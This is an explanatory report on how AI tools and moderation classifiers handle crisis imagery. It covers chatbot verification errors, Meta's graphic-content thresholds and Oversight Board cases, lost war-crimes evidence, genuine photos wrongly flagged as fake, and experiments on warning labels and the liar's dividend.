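Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten pictures by photojournalists, and all seven failed to correctly identify where the pictures came from, according to AFP (2025). The sample is small, and the models are now more than a year old. AFP also found that Gemini had classified an image of a protest as genuine, although Google's own AI had generated it.

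The number of questions also matters. If half of the 130,000 Grok posts in DFRLab's collection were attempts to verify something, and only 2% of those were wrong, Grok would still have published about 1,300 wrong answers in four days. Journalists write about the errors they notice, which are the ones that spread. These cases show that serious errors happen, but not how often. No one has yet published a test that gave the newest models, with search switched on, a large set of genuine crisis photographs within hours of their appearance.

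For now, it makes sense to ask chatbots for clues instead of verdicts. Mahadevan recommends asking what is visible, what any text says and which details are too blurred to identify, and avoiding questions such as "Is this real?" Berry would use a tool that gives references he can check himself. A reference helps only if it shows the same picture, which the NBC report did not. Someone who gets a place name such as "Jakarta" can check it by asking which cemetery, finding it on a map and comparing the layout with the photograph, as Alt News did for Minab.

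## What is lost when software removes graphic images?

Some image software classifies what a picture shows, such as a collapsed bridge, an open wound or a dead body, but does not judge whether the picture is real. Relief organisations use such classifiers to find pictures of damage, and platforms use them to find gore. A platform's software may therefore remove a genuine, correctly captioned and important photograph because it shows a corpse.

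Engineers train these classifiers on pictures that people have labelled. For a new picture, the network computes a number z for each class, then converts these numbers into shares that add up to 100%. The share for class k is e^(zₖ) divided by the sum of e^(z) over all the classes. If a damage classifier computes z as 2 for "severe", 1 for "mild" and 0 for "none", the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%, and it labels the picture "severe" because that share is the largest. A platform can instead set a threshold and act on any picture whose share for "graphic" is above it.

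### Sorting disaster pictures

*Automatic Image Filtering on Social Networks Using Deep Learning and Perceptual Hashing* (Nguyen, Ofli and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system for disaster relief. Volunteers who label pictures after a disaster waste much of their time on advertisements and repeated images, so the system removes these first.

1. It collects tweets that contain chosen keywords or hashtags and downloads their pictures.
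2. A relevance filter discards cartoons, banners, celebrity photographs and the like.
3. A perceptual hash, pHash, finds near-copies of pictures that have already arrived, and the system discards them.
4. A classifier grades the damage in the remaining pictures as severe, mild or little to none.

Volunteers and paid workers labelled 34,562 pictures from a typhoon, a hurricane and two earthquakes. "Severe" meant, for example, a building nobody could live in or a road nobody could drive on. "Mild" meant partial damage, such as a bridge that people could still use. The damage classifier had these results on a collection without duplicates or irrelevant pictures.

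| Damage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 86% | 85% |
| Mild | 55% | 14% |
| Little to none | 86% | 95% |

The classifier missed 86% of the images showing mild damage. Nguyen and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of examples, since only 483 of the 6,000 images in that experiment showed mild damage.

The relevance filter had 99% precision and 97% recall, but its test was easy. The irrelevant examples were pictures in which an object-recognition network had found things like menus, suits and websites, which look nothing like rubble. On the rest of the researchers' collection, the filter discarded 3% of the pictures of severe damage and 9% of those of mild damage. Together, the two filters cut the collection by 62%, which would save volunteers a lot of work.

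None of this tests whether a picture is true. The people who labelled the pictures graded only the destruction they could see. A convincing AI-generated picture of a flooded town with a broken bridge therefore belongs in the "severe" class, as does a real photograph of a similar flood in another country ten years ago. The classifier would be right by its own definition, but a relief team that relied on it could go to the wrong place. Removing duplicates could make this worse, because the system keeps whichever copy arrives first and may discard an original as a near-copy if a doctored version arrived before it. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that they hadn't evaluated whether the images were true and planned to do so later.

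### Finding violence and gore

Violence classifiers have the same limitation. *SafeVision* (2025), a paper on an image-screening system, includes combat scenes and injured people in its "violence" class. The "graphic-media" label in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) covers photographs of dead bodies and of actors made up to look dead. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) separates real gore from gore in films and games, but only where the fiction is obvious, so a realistic AI picture of a massacre would probably count as real.

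Training labels can be wrong too. *VModA* (2025) found that some pictures in a collection of blood images contained red or frightening colours but no blood. A classifier trained on such examples could learn to flag red things in general.

Detecting gore, even perfectly, does not reveal why someone posted a picture. A survivor might post a photograph of bodies in a street to accuse the killers, and a supporter of the killers might post the same photograph to celebrate. Software that examines only the pixels must give both posts the same score. The caption often makes the purpose clear, and multimodal models can analyse it together with the picture. Meta's Oversight Board thinks such models may get better at recognising posts that raise awareness of abuses, but it wants Meta to publish tests and allow independent oversight.

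### The Al-Shifa hospital video

In the second week of November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video that appeared to have been filmed just after a strike at or near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza City. It showed injured and lifeless people on the ground, including a child with a severe head injury who appeared to be dead. In the caption, the user blamed the Israeli army and tagged human rights and news organisations.

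Meta's software removed the post for breaking the rules on graphic content. The user appealed, and the software rejected the appeal because a classifier rated the video as very likely to break the rules. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, published that December, found that nobody at Meta had reviewed the video at either stage. An appeal that depends on another classifier score is unlikely to reverse a mistaken removal.

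The rule banned videos of people with visible internal organs outside medical settings. After the Board took up the case, Meta looked at the video again and couldn't tell whether it showed any. Meta also said that even if it did, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was raising awareness. But the written rule didn't give reviewers that option, and the Board found no sign that Meta's software could apply it automatically.

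Meta restored the video behind a warning screen, limited it to adults and stopped recommending it. PBS's *Meta's oversight board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos* notes that fewer people saw it as a result. Meta's Oversight Board approved of the warning screen and the age limit but objected to the loss of recommendations, because adults could already decide whether to click through and the public had a strong interest in seeing evidence of possible abuses.

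### What a lower threshold does

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the thresholds of several classifiers, including the one for graphic violence, for posts from Israel and Gaza. It said its platforms had seen an exceptional surge of violent content and that it was putting safety first. The change was meant to be temporary, but Meta hadn't reversed it by 11 December.

A lower threshold reduces missed violations and increases wrongful removals. In an invented example, a classifier checks 1,000 war posts, of which 200 break the rules and 800 don't.

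| Score needed for removal | Rule-breaking posts removed | Permitted posts removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 120 | 8 | 94% |
| 70% | 160 | 40 | 80% |

Lowering the threshold removes 72 more posts, of which only 40 break the rules. These extra removals have a precision of 56%, much worse than the overall 80%, because the classifier gave these posts lower scores.

A surge of violent content can justify removing images at lower classifier scores. If a larger share of posts break the rules, any given score is more likely to indicate a real violation, and reviewers may be too busy to check doubtful cases. But a war also produces many more permitted pictures of wounds and bodies, which a classifier can't easily separate from banned ones, so a surge doesn't show that a lower score has become more reliable.

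Under the rule that sets thresholds by the harm each kind of error does, Meta would also have good reason to lower them if missing a violation had become more harmful. This was plausible in the first days, when attackers were broadcasting their violence on social media. The Board thought the situation in Gaza in November was different. Journalists had limited access, internet connections were failing, and residents' posts were an important source of information.

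The Board said only that the lower threshold "may" have contributed to the removal of the hospital video. A classifier rejected the appeal with high confidence, so the software might have removed the video under the old threshold too. Meta accepted the decision but planned no concrete policy changes to its automated moderation, according to The Daily Beast's *Meta Oversight Board Reverses Decision to Take Down 2 Israel-Hamas Videos*.

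### Raising the threshold in 2025

Meta moved in the opposite direction in January 2025, when it raised the thresholds of its automated systems, turned off some that made too many mistakes, and required more than one review before certain removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half by the end of March. Over the same period, the estimated share of Facebook views that were of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%.

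One would expect this trade-off, but the figures don't isolate the effect of the thresholds. Meta attributed the rise partly to its work on reducing mistakes and partly to people sharing more such content. The fall in mistakes also covers all kinds of posts.

Prevalence had reached 0.20–0.21% by the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, which attributes the latest rise to real-world events. This figure isn't directly comparable with those from early 2025 because reviewer training and measurement changed in between.

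The same report puts the precision of Meta's removals at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in 11 or 12 was a mistake. These averages cover all of Meta's rules, so precision for war pictures could be quite different. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* uses a more flattering measure, putting wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted. With hundreds of billions of posts in a quarter, that could still mean more than 100 million wrongful removals.

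### The hostage video and the case for removal

The Board's second case, decided alongside Al-Shifa, concerned a video from 7 October in which an Israeli woman begs for her life as her kidnappers drive her away on a motorbike. About a week after the attack, a Facebook user posted the video with a caption urging people to watch it to understand what had happened. Meta had put a copy in one of its image-matching banks, and its software matched the post to that copy and removed it.

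According to the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, the removal followed the rule in force at the time. That rule banned footage showing identifiable victims at the moment of a designated terrorist attack, even if the person sharing it condemned the attack. The software had identified the video correctly, so the dispute was about the rule.

Meta banned the footage to protect the hostages' dignity and to keep people from using it to celebrate or promote the attack. The Board agreed with the original ban. Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were broadcasting videos in the first week, and people feared that executions would follow. The Geneva Conventions protect hostages from humiliating treatment, including exposure to public curiosity. Spreading such a video can also help kidnappers pressure a government.

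But the reasons people shared the footage soon changed. The woman's family used the video in its campaign for her release, and the Israeli government showed footage to journalists while other people were denying the atrocities. Meta responded in stages:

- Around 20 October, it allowed the videos behind a warning screen, but only from accounts in "cross-check", a programme that guarantees extra human review.
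- On 16 November, it extended the exception to everyone, but only for new posts.
- On 5 December, it told the public.

The Board thought Meta should have acted sooner. Meta had presented cross-check as a way to prevent mistakes, and the Board also criticised the company for using it to give selected accounts more permissive rules. Meta had limited the harm to ordinary users by not adding a strike to their accounts when its banks removed a video.

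Platforms have other reasons to remove or restrict graphic images. The images can distress people who come across them unexpectedly, and the Board accepts that keeping them from children protects children's health. Relatives may not want strangers to see how someone died, and Meta removes pictures of a violent death if a family member asks. Some posts can lead to more violence. Myanmar's military used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya during its 2017 campaign of ethnic cleansing, and Facebook later admitted that it had failed to prevent this kind of use.

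### Warning screens and age checks

A warning screen addresses some of these concerns while leaving the picture available. It keeps people from seeing gore by accident, but it does less to protect a victim whose face is visible to anyone who clicks through.

Some pictures of dead people don't need a warning screen. The Board thought one was appropriate for the Al-Shifa video, which showed dead and injured people at close range. In an earlier case, it had rejected a screen for a photograph of a body lying far from the camera, with the face hidden and no clear signs of violence.

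Meta's rules also treat still images and videos differently. In 2025 a Ukrainian news organisation posted a video that included a still image of a soldier's slit throat, as evidence that Russian forces had tortured him. Meta removed the post under a rule against videos of throat-slitting. The Oversight Board's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026) reports that Meta later recognised the removal as a mistake, because its policy is to put still images of this kind behind a warning screen. The decision doesn't say whether software or a person made the error.

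Age checks can be a bigger barrier than a warning screen. In July 2025 Britain's Online Safety Act began requiring platforms to protect children from harmful content. The BBC's *Some Gaza and Ukraine posts blocked under new age checks* found that X had restricted a video of a man in Gaza searching the rubble for his family's bodies, although it showed no bodies or other graphic images. X had also restricted a clip of a drone exploding over Ukraine that hurt nobody, and a post with Goya's painting of Saturn eating his son. Users who hadn't verified their age couldn't see any of these posts.

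Reddit restricted whole communities, including one with 48,000 members that often shared footage from Ukraine. 404 Media's *UK Users Need to Post Selfie or Photo ID* reports that British users had to submit a selfie or identity document to enter some war-footage communities. Such restrictions also affect adults who browse without logging in, who make up as much as 37% of users on X and 59% on Reddit.

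The BBC couldn't tell how many public-interest posts the platforms had restricted, and neither company explained how it chose them. The BBC also found that the checks were keeping a lot of violent and pornographic material from accounts that hadn't verified their user's age, as the law intended. X lifted the restriction on the Gaza video after the BBC asked about it.

### Evidence that disappears

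Graphic images can help convict people of war crimes. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable*, published in 2020, reports at least ten cases in Germany, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden in which prosecutors used videos or photographs from social media to convict people linked to war crimes in Iraq and Syria. In one, a Dutch court convicted a man who had posed beside a corpse on a crucifix and posted the photograph on Facebook. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli based largely on seven videos of killings, some posted by his own unit.

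Software that could recognise why someone posted an image wouldn't have protected the Dutch photograph. A platform would have good reason to remove a picture of a man posing with a corpse, but prosecutors needed it because the man had posted it himself.

In April 2020 Human Rights Watch checked the social media links it had used in its reports to support allegations of abuse. It also obtained figures from the Syrian Archive and the Yemeni Archive, two projects that save copies of such material. The table shows how much was no longer online.

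| Material | Items | No longer available |
|---|---|---|
| Links in Human Rights Watch reports | 5,396 | 619 (11%) |
| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 (21%) |
| Syrian Archive, tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 (12%) |
| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 (14%) |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 (8%) |

Platforms may not have removed all of these items. Users also delete posts or make them private, and the error messages rarely gave a clear reason. The US-led coalition in Iraq, for example, took down its own video of an airstrike after a journalist asked about it. The coalition had described the target as a car-bomb factory, but the strike hit the homes of two brothers and killed four members of their family.

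The figures also leave out anything that disappeared before someone saved a copy or a link. Between January and March 2020, YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos for all reasons, and half of them had never been viewed. The Intercept (2017) reported that first-hand accounts of killings and ethnic cleansing could vanish before investigators noticed them.

In 2023 the BBC tested whether social media platforms would remove footage by Ihor Zakharenko, who had filmed the bodies of 17 civilians killed by Russian forces near Kyiv. The New Arab's *Tech companies' use of AI risks erasing evidence of potential war crimes* reports that the journalists uploaded four of his videos from dummy accounts, and Instagram removed three within a minute. YouTube put age restrictions on the same three, then removed them ten minutes later. It also rejected an appeal that described them as evidence of war crimes,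 according to the BBC article as republished by RTC 89 FM. Four videos are too few to estimate an error rate, and an established news account might have had a different result. Zakharenko said that Russians were calling such images fake, so the removals took away evidence against that claim.

### Shared lists of terrorist content

A removal decision on one platform can also affect others. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to build a shared database of hashes of terrorist content. They later founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members use the database. When one company adds a hash, others can use it to block matching uploads before anyone sees them.

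Governments pressed for faster removals after March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack. Matching is especially useful for such videos because copies can spread faster than reviewers can find them. The forum later had one category for content from Christchurch and similar incidents, and another for graphic violence against defenceless people. By July 2020 the database contained more than 300,000 hashes.

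A hash identifies the material but doesn't record why someone is posting it. An investigator who uploads an unaltered copy of an execution video could therefore trigger the same match as a supporter of the killers. Each company can decide what to do with a match, but Human Rights Watch thought smaller companies would probably remove matches automatically because they couldn't afford to review them. A mistake like adding the Colombian cartoon to a bank of banned images could then spread beyond one company's platforms.

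People outside the member companies can't inspect the database, so they can't tell how often this happens. Human Rights Watch found that simple edits, such as shortening a video, could get around the matching. A propagandist may therefore edit a video to avoid a block that stops a witness from sharing the original.

### Keeping a copy

Human Rights Watch accepts that platforms should remove posts that incite violence, but it wants an independent organisation to store removed material that may be evidence and give investigators access. The United States similarly requires platforms to take down images of child sexual abuse, preserve them for 90 days and send copies to a national centre. War crimes evidence would be harder to define, and privacy law can hinder its disclosure. In 2020 Facebook cited a US law on stored communications when it opposed Gambia's request for deleted posts by Myanmar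 officials for use in its genocide case. Facebook gave some preserved data to a United Nations investigation later the same month.

In 2023, Meta told the Oversight Board that it kept rule-breaking content for one year. War crimes investigations often start much later than that. Meta has since briefed the Board on a new approach to preserving evidence of atrocities, but the Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026) notes that Meta has not published the details.

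That decision, from September 2026, also shows why an archive isn't enough. In January, Iranian security forces had killed protesters while the authorities shut down the internet. The following month, one Instagram user posted a video of dead and badly injured people at a Tehran hospital, and another posted one from morgues in Mashhad. Meta removed both and restored them only after the Board intervened. The second user had wanted to help people find their relatives' bodies. Families searching that week couldn't have used a private copy, though one might eventually help a prosecutor.

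## Who is harmed by a wrong flag, and who by a missed fake?

A genuine picture can stay online and still lose its value as evidence if people think it is fake. The person who took it or appears in it may then have to persuade strangers that it is real. A missed fake can harm people who act on it, as well as survivors of a real event, because their pictures become easier to dismiss once someone exposes the fake.

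### Saeed Ismail's blanket

Saeed Ismail had to leave his home in northern Gaza at 22, and he went online to raise money to feed his family. Accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being AI-generated because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled, and he spent hours arguing that he was a real person. Alimardani and Rigot explain that mass-produced textiles often carry misspelt English as decoration. They give no figure for lost donations, so the documented harm is his lost time and distress.

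Alimardani and Rigot mention no detector in this case. People judged the picture by eye, using the rule of thumb that garbled lettering means AI. Like any other test, this rule has a false-positive rate, which is likely to be highest in places where shops sell blankets with misspelt lettering. Practice does not help much either, since people who repeated Pavão's online test improved little.

Discussions of AI and denial often mix accusations like this with mistakes made by software. The table separates the two, using only genuine pictures and videos.

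| Picture or video | Who or what got it wrong | Whose honesty came into question |
|---|---|---|
| Burnt body, October 2023 | AI or Not, a detector | The Israeli prime minister's office |
| Trump raising his fist, July 2024 | Meta's matching software | The photographer and people who shared the picture |
| Mariam Dawwas, August 2025 | Grok | Aymeric Caron, who posted the picture |
| Food queue in Rafah, May 2025 | Social media users | The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation |
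| Saeed Ismail's appeals | Bluesky users | Saeed Ismail |
| Graves at Minab, March 2026 | Grok, and separately some Iranian opposition accounts | Iranian officials and bereaved families |

A company can correct faulty software for all its users at once, but it can't as easily correct thousands of people who have learned to look for misspelt words. A better detector would therefore have done little for Ismail unless his accusers had used it and believed the result. Software errors and people's mistaken suspicions also reinforce each other. People who already doubted the video of Netanyahu in a café uploaded it to Hive and got a wrong score that they could show others.

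The food queue video is a harder case. It showed people cheering as they waited at an aid site run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which had US and Israeli backing. Critics called the video AI-generated, but Hany Farid found no sign of that. Alimardani and Rigot think the footage was real but served as propaganda, and that the critics were right to distrust the foundation. Calling the video AI-generated may have helped the foundation, because that claim was easier to disprove than an objection to how the video portrayed the aid operation.

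Iran's government had spent decades dismissing evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication. At Minab, its opponents did the same with evidence of violence against Iranians. The parents had no part in either campaign, but they had to prove that their children's deaths were real.

### Warnings that people didn't trust

During the June 2025 war, Israel sent messages telling residents of Tehran to leave areas it was about to bomb. According to Alimardani and Rigot, some messages described the areas vaguely or inaccurately, and others came in the middle of the night during an internet blackout. AI-generated emergency alerts and fake official messages were circulating at the same time.

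A resident who believed a fake alert might flee needlessly, perhaps into danger, while one who dismissed a real alert might stay in a building that was about to be hit. Alimardani and Rigot say that distrust increased the risk to civilians, but they don't identify anyone who died because of it. They also trace much of the distrust to causes older than AI, including decades of official lies in Iran and Israel's record of deception.

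An AI detector would have been little help to these residents, because a real warning could include an AI-made map and someone could type a false warning by hand. Residents needed to know who had sent the message and whether the sender was telling the truth, but they had few independent ways to check during a blackout.

### The bridge at Lancaster

On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire in north-west England. A picture then spread on social media that appeared to show serious damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Misbar's *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K. Bridge Collapse* (2025) reports that Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of the picture at 00:30 and immediately stopped trains over the bridge.

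Engineers found no damage to the bridge. The stoppage lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). A Network Rail spokesperson said the hoax had caused "a completely unnecessary delay to passengers at a cost to the taxpayer" and added to the workload of frontline staff. *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, says that nobody had verified the picture's origin, though people suspected AI, and that it was an open question who should pay for the delays.

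Network Rail didn't need to believe the picture to stop the trains, though Misbar describes it as "falling for" the hoax. The rail minister, Hendy (2025), explains in *Railways*, a written answer to Parliament, that staff treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. They slow or stop trains and send someone to inspect the site while they check the report against cameras, drivers' accounts and structural sensors.

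A detector probably wouldn't have kept the trains running. Suppose staff first gave the picture a 20% chance of being real and then tried Gemini, which flagged 60% of AI images and 1.6% of genuine photographs in the test by Yu and colleagues. An AI flag would have reduced the chance that the picture was real to about 0.7%. But if sending a train over a broken bridge is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, stopping is the better choice whenever the chance of damage is above about 0.1%, so someone still had to inspect the bridge.

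*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI images used as evidence, recommends confirming a picture through independent channels before taking any consequential decision. That suits an accounts department looking at a screenshot of a payment, which can usually wait, but a railway that receives a picture of damage has to act while it checks. If repeated hoaxes taught its staff to wait, passengers would be at risk when the damage was real.

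### A picture that moved the market

In May 2023, an AI-generated picture appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US defence department. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, write that it caused a dip in the stock market. Share prices move for many reasons, so this link is less certain than the one at Lancaster, where the operator said it stopped trains because of a picture.

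If the picture did cause the dip, people who sold at the lower price and missed the recovery lost money to those who bought from them. A correction an hour later wouldn't undo the trades, so a warning about this kind of fake is useful only if it arrives within minutes.

### Fakes that discredit real events

In April 2024, someone used AI to alter a photograph of an injured man at Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza so that he appeared to have a third leg. People then shared the altered image as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. Tal Hagin, an open-source analyst, traced the original photograph, but the altered version kept circulating.

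This fake helped the people who spread it because viewers could tell it was fake. A correct AI flag would have seemed to confirm their story, so the best response was the original photograph.

An AI picture of a film crew in Gaza could instead lead people to doubt real hardship. Heavy rain flooded thousands of tents there in early November 2026, and a collapsing sand dune killed three children and their pregnant mother. The picture showed cameras around children in an artificial pool, as if journalists had staged the flooding. In *AI image attempts to cast doubt on Gaza flooding hardship*, a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, Driver found that the original Facebook post had an AI label. Two days later, another post said the picture had been "verified as genuine and not AI". Google's SynthID site, which could by then also identify OpenAI's marks, showed that OpenAI's software had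 made or edited the picture. The camera's screen also showed a different scene from the one in front of it.

A fake can also damage the cause it appears to support. In April 2026 the pro-Israel commentator Eyal Yakoby posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran, claiming it showed the killing of protesters that January. The killings were real, but fact-checkers at BBC Verify and Full Fact debunked the picture. Alimardani and Rigot argue that this gave Iran's government a reason to call all evidence of the massacre suspect. That is plausible, though they don't cite an official who used the picture this way.

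Real pictures of the crackdown were scarce and hard to authenticate. Witnesses in Shiraz sent the human rights organisation WITNESS photographs of blood on a pavement. The photographs showed only the ground, because raising the phone any higher might have attracted attention. A woman in Tehran, whom Alimardani and Rigot call Shahla, watched cleaners wash blood from the streets but took no pictures. Guards at checkpoints were searching phones and detaining people who had footage of the protests. The precautions that protected these witnesses also left fact-checkers without the buildings, signs and faces they could use.

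The Human Rights Activists News Agency has since compiled a 1,350-page record of the crackdown that lists people by name. One fake picture can't discredit a record like that as easily as it can discredit another picture.

People can also use fakes to discredit witnesses. A human rights defender from Tigray, whom Alimardani and Rigot call Almaz, said that opponents edited pictures and videos to fabricate evidence against her during Ethiopia's war of 2020–2022. The government had cut communications, so few other people could document abuses. Destroying her credibility could therefore discredit many true reports.

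### What a false warning does to a true report

Cases show that these harms happen, but not how often. Wu and colleagues say the same about the incidents they collected. Experiments can measure some effects on belief, though in artificial conditions and mostly with text.

In April 2017, researchers tested whether a false warning makes people reject accurate information. They showed 434 American adults a four-minute video of speeches in Congress, followed by one of three versions of a news article about it. One version was accurate, one had 11 of its 20 facts changed, and one was too vague to contain the facts. Half of each group then saw a warning that some of the article was inaccurate. Finally, everyone took a 20-question test on the video.

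People who read the vague article answered about 59% of the questions correctly, compared with about 75% for the accurate article. The false warning took away some of this gain, lowering scores by about 8 percentage points on nine of the questions and by 5 points on the other 11, though only the 8-point drop was statistically significant. The warning also made people less sure of what they had seen, and they rejected all the listed answers on about 15% of the questions, compared with 7% without it.

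The clearest effect of a warning was to lower the article's credibility, by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. The drop did not differ significantly between accurate and inaccurate articles. This is the most relevant result for a photographer or newsroom whose work is wrongly labeled. Readers may still learn from the report but trust its source less.

Deserved warnings undid about half of the damage. Among people who had read the altered article, a warning raised the share of changed facts they got right from 46% to 52%, compared with 59% for people who had read nothing specific. The experiment used a vague warning about a whole article, so a label that names the exact error might do better. Its participants had also watched the event themselves, which few people in a crisis can do.

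### What unlabelled fakes gain

A correct flag can have a side effect too. If some false pictures have warnings, viewers may assume that the rest have passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, show why this can be a reasonable inference. Suppose a reader gives a news item a probability p of being true and thinks that fact-checkers have examined a share c of all items. In a simplified version of their model, where checkers make no mistakes, the probability that an item without a warning is true is

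p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

Suppose a reader initially thinks an item has a 50% chance of being true. If the reader believes checkers have examined half of all items, the missing warning raises that probability to 67%. If the reader believes checkers have examined only 1%, it stays at about 50%. The danger is therefore greatest when people overestimate how much checking takes place.

Pennycook and colleagues tested this by asking 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines, shown with pictures as they would be on Facebook. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group without warnings gave false headlines an average rating of 0.220. The other group gave an average of 0.187 to false headlines with a warning and 0.229 to those without one. Both effects were small,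 but more than a fifth of the people asked about unmarked headlines thought that fact-checkers had verified them.

A later experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing.

| Headlines | No stamps in use | "FALSE" stamps in use |
|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% |

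The stamps covered three-quarters of the false headlines, so overall sharing of false headlines still fell, from 29.8% to about 21%. If the effects stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about a third of the false headlines would do more harm than good. The break-even point is probably lower on a real platform, because participants knew that checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, and people who know that checks are rare should read less into a missing stamp.

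Adding "TRUE" stamps to verified headlines removed the problem, because it made clear that unmarked headlines had not been checked. In the first hours of a disaster, though, there may be few verified pictures to stamp.

### Does crying "fake" work?

Because fakes exist, people confronted with real evidence can claim that it is fake. The advantage they gain is called the liar's dividend, and it doesn't require AI. In 2017, for example, the Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos".

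In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured the advantage in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which a former politician said something offensive. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented response calling the story false. It argued either that nobody can tell what is true any more or that political opponents were behind the story. The table shows how much each response raised support for the politician, in standard deviations.

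| Form of the evidence | "Nobody can tell what is true" | "My opponents are behind this" |
|---|---|---|
| Text, four experiments combined | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video, November 2022 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

Schiff and colleagues consider an effect of 0.2 medium-sized. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read the text and saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw a claim of fakery. The claims worked on supporters and independents, and to a lesser extent on opponents. They didn't reduce trust in the media.

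The evidence is weaker that the claims work by changing what people believe. In the last experiment, participants were asked whether the politician had really made the remarks. Of those who saw no response, 44% said yes, compared with 35–36% of those who saw a claim of fakery. Earlier experiments with a vaguer question found no consistent change. The claims worked better than silence or an apology and at least as well as a plain denial, so much of the benefit may come from denying the story rather than from mentioning fakes. In one of the experiments, a fact-check eliminated the benefit.

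None of the experiments used still photographs, so they don't show whether a picture of an atrocity would be as hard to deny as a video. The videos may also have been persuasive partly because convincing fakes were rare. The share of participants who hadn't heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022. AI video has improved a lot since then, which gives viewers a better reason to believe the claim that a real video is fake. A politician's offensive remark also matters less to most people than a killing in a war, where loyalties are stronger and viewers may be thousands of miles away.

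### AI labels on true stories

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested AI labels on images. They first held focus groups with 18 people from Europe and the United States, who thought the labels would help them avoid deception but doubted that platforms could apply them well. They then asked 1,354 survey participants to judge whether news posts were true. The posts combined AI-generated or human-made images with true or false claims, and some of the labels were wrong.

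Most earlier work on AI labels had used text, and one experiment on images had included only misleading AI pictures, so it couldn't detect whether labels made people doubt true stories. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that they did. Labels also increased belief in false claims with human-made images, which resembles what Pennycook and colleagues found for headlines without warnings. People were using a label about how the picture was made to judge whether the story was true.

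Experiments with text are the closest comparison to a genuine photograph wrongly labelled as AI. Altay and Gilardi, whose work Höltervennhoff and colleagues summarise, found that AI labels reduced trust in headlines even when the headlines were true or written by people. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole text. Li and Yang found no significant effect on accuracy or credibility in a similar study. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) suggests that the samples may explain some of the disagreement, because earlier studies relied on volunteers. That paper used a probability sample of British adults and found that a label made an article seem less accurate but had few wider effects.

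A label's wording also affects how people respond. LeeYouk reviews experiments in which AI-origin labels and warnings about being misled both reduced belief in misleading posts. The AI-origin labels had little effect on whether people would engage with the posts, while the warnings were better at discouraging sharing. A platform that wants to stop a false rumour therefore has good reason to label the post as misleading rather than as AI-generated.

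An explanation may also protect people who use AI honestly. In a study by Li and Lu that LeeYouk cites, people reacted better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used them to save money or gave no reason. The images still reduced trust in the publisher compared with photographs, so a newsroom that replaces a witness's picture with an AI image to keep the witness safe may lose credibility.

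## What do platforms do in a crisis, and how is a wrong flag corrected?

On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posted a 23-second AI-generated video of ruined buildings with the words "Live now – Haifa". The page claimed to be a news source and had 161,000 followers, and the user who posted the video was in the Philippines. Nobody at Meta had looked at the video by the time it had more than 700,000 views. The Oversight Board's March 2026 decision, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, describes what happened at each stage.

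### How the Haifa video stayed up

Meta's software put the video in the fact-checkers' queue on the day it appeared, but no fact-checker reviewed it. Six users reported it nine times in total, and the software didn't send any of those reports to a person. Commenters pointed out that the video, in which white birds flew unrealistically, was AI-generated. AFP had debunked a very similar video from TikTok.

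Users who report fake content don't always identify it as fake. The user who took the case to the Board had complained that Meta was allowing "terrorism acts" and gave no clear sign of knowing that the video was AI-generated.

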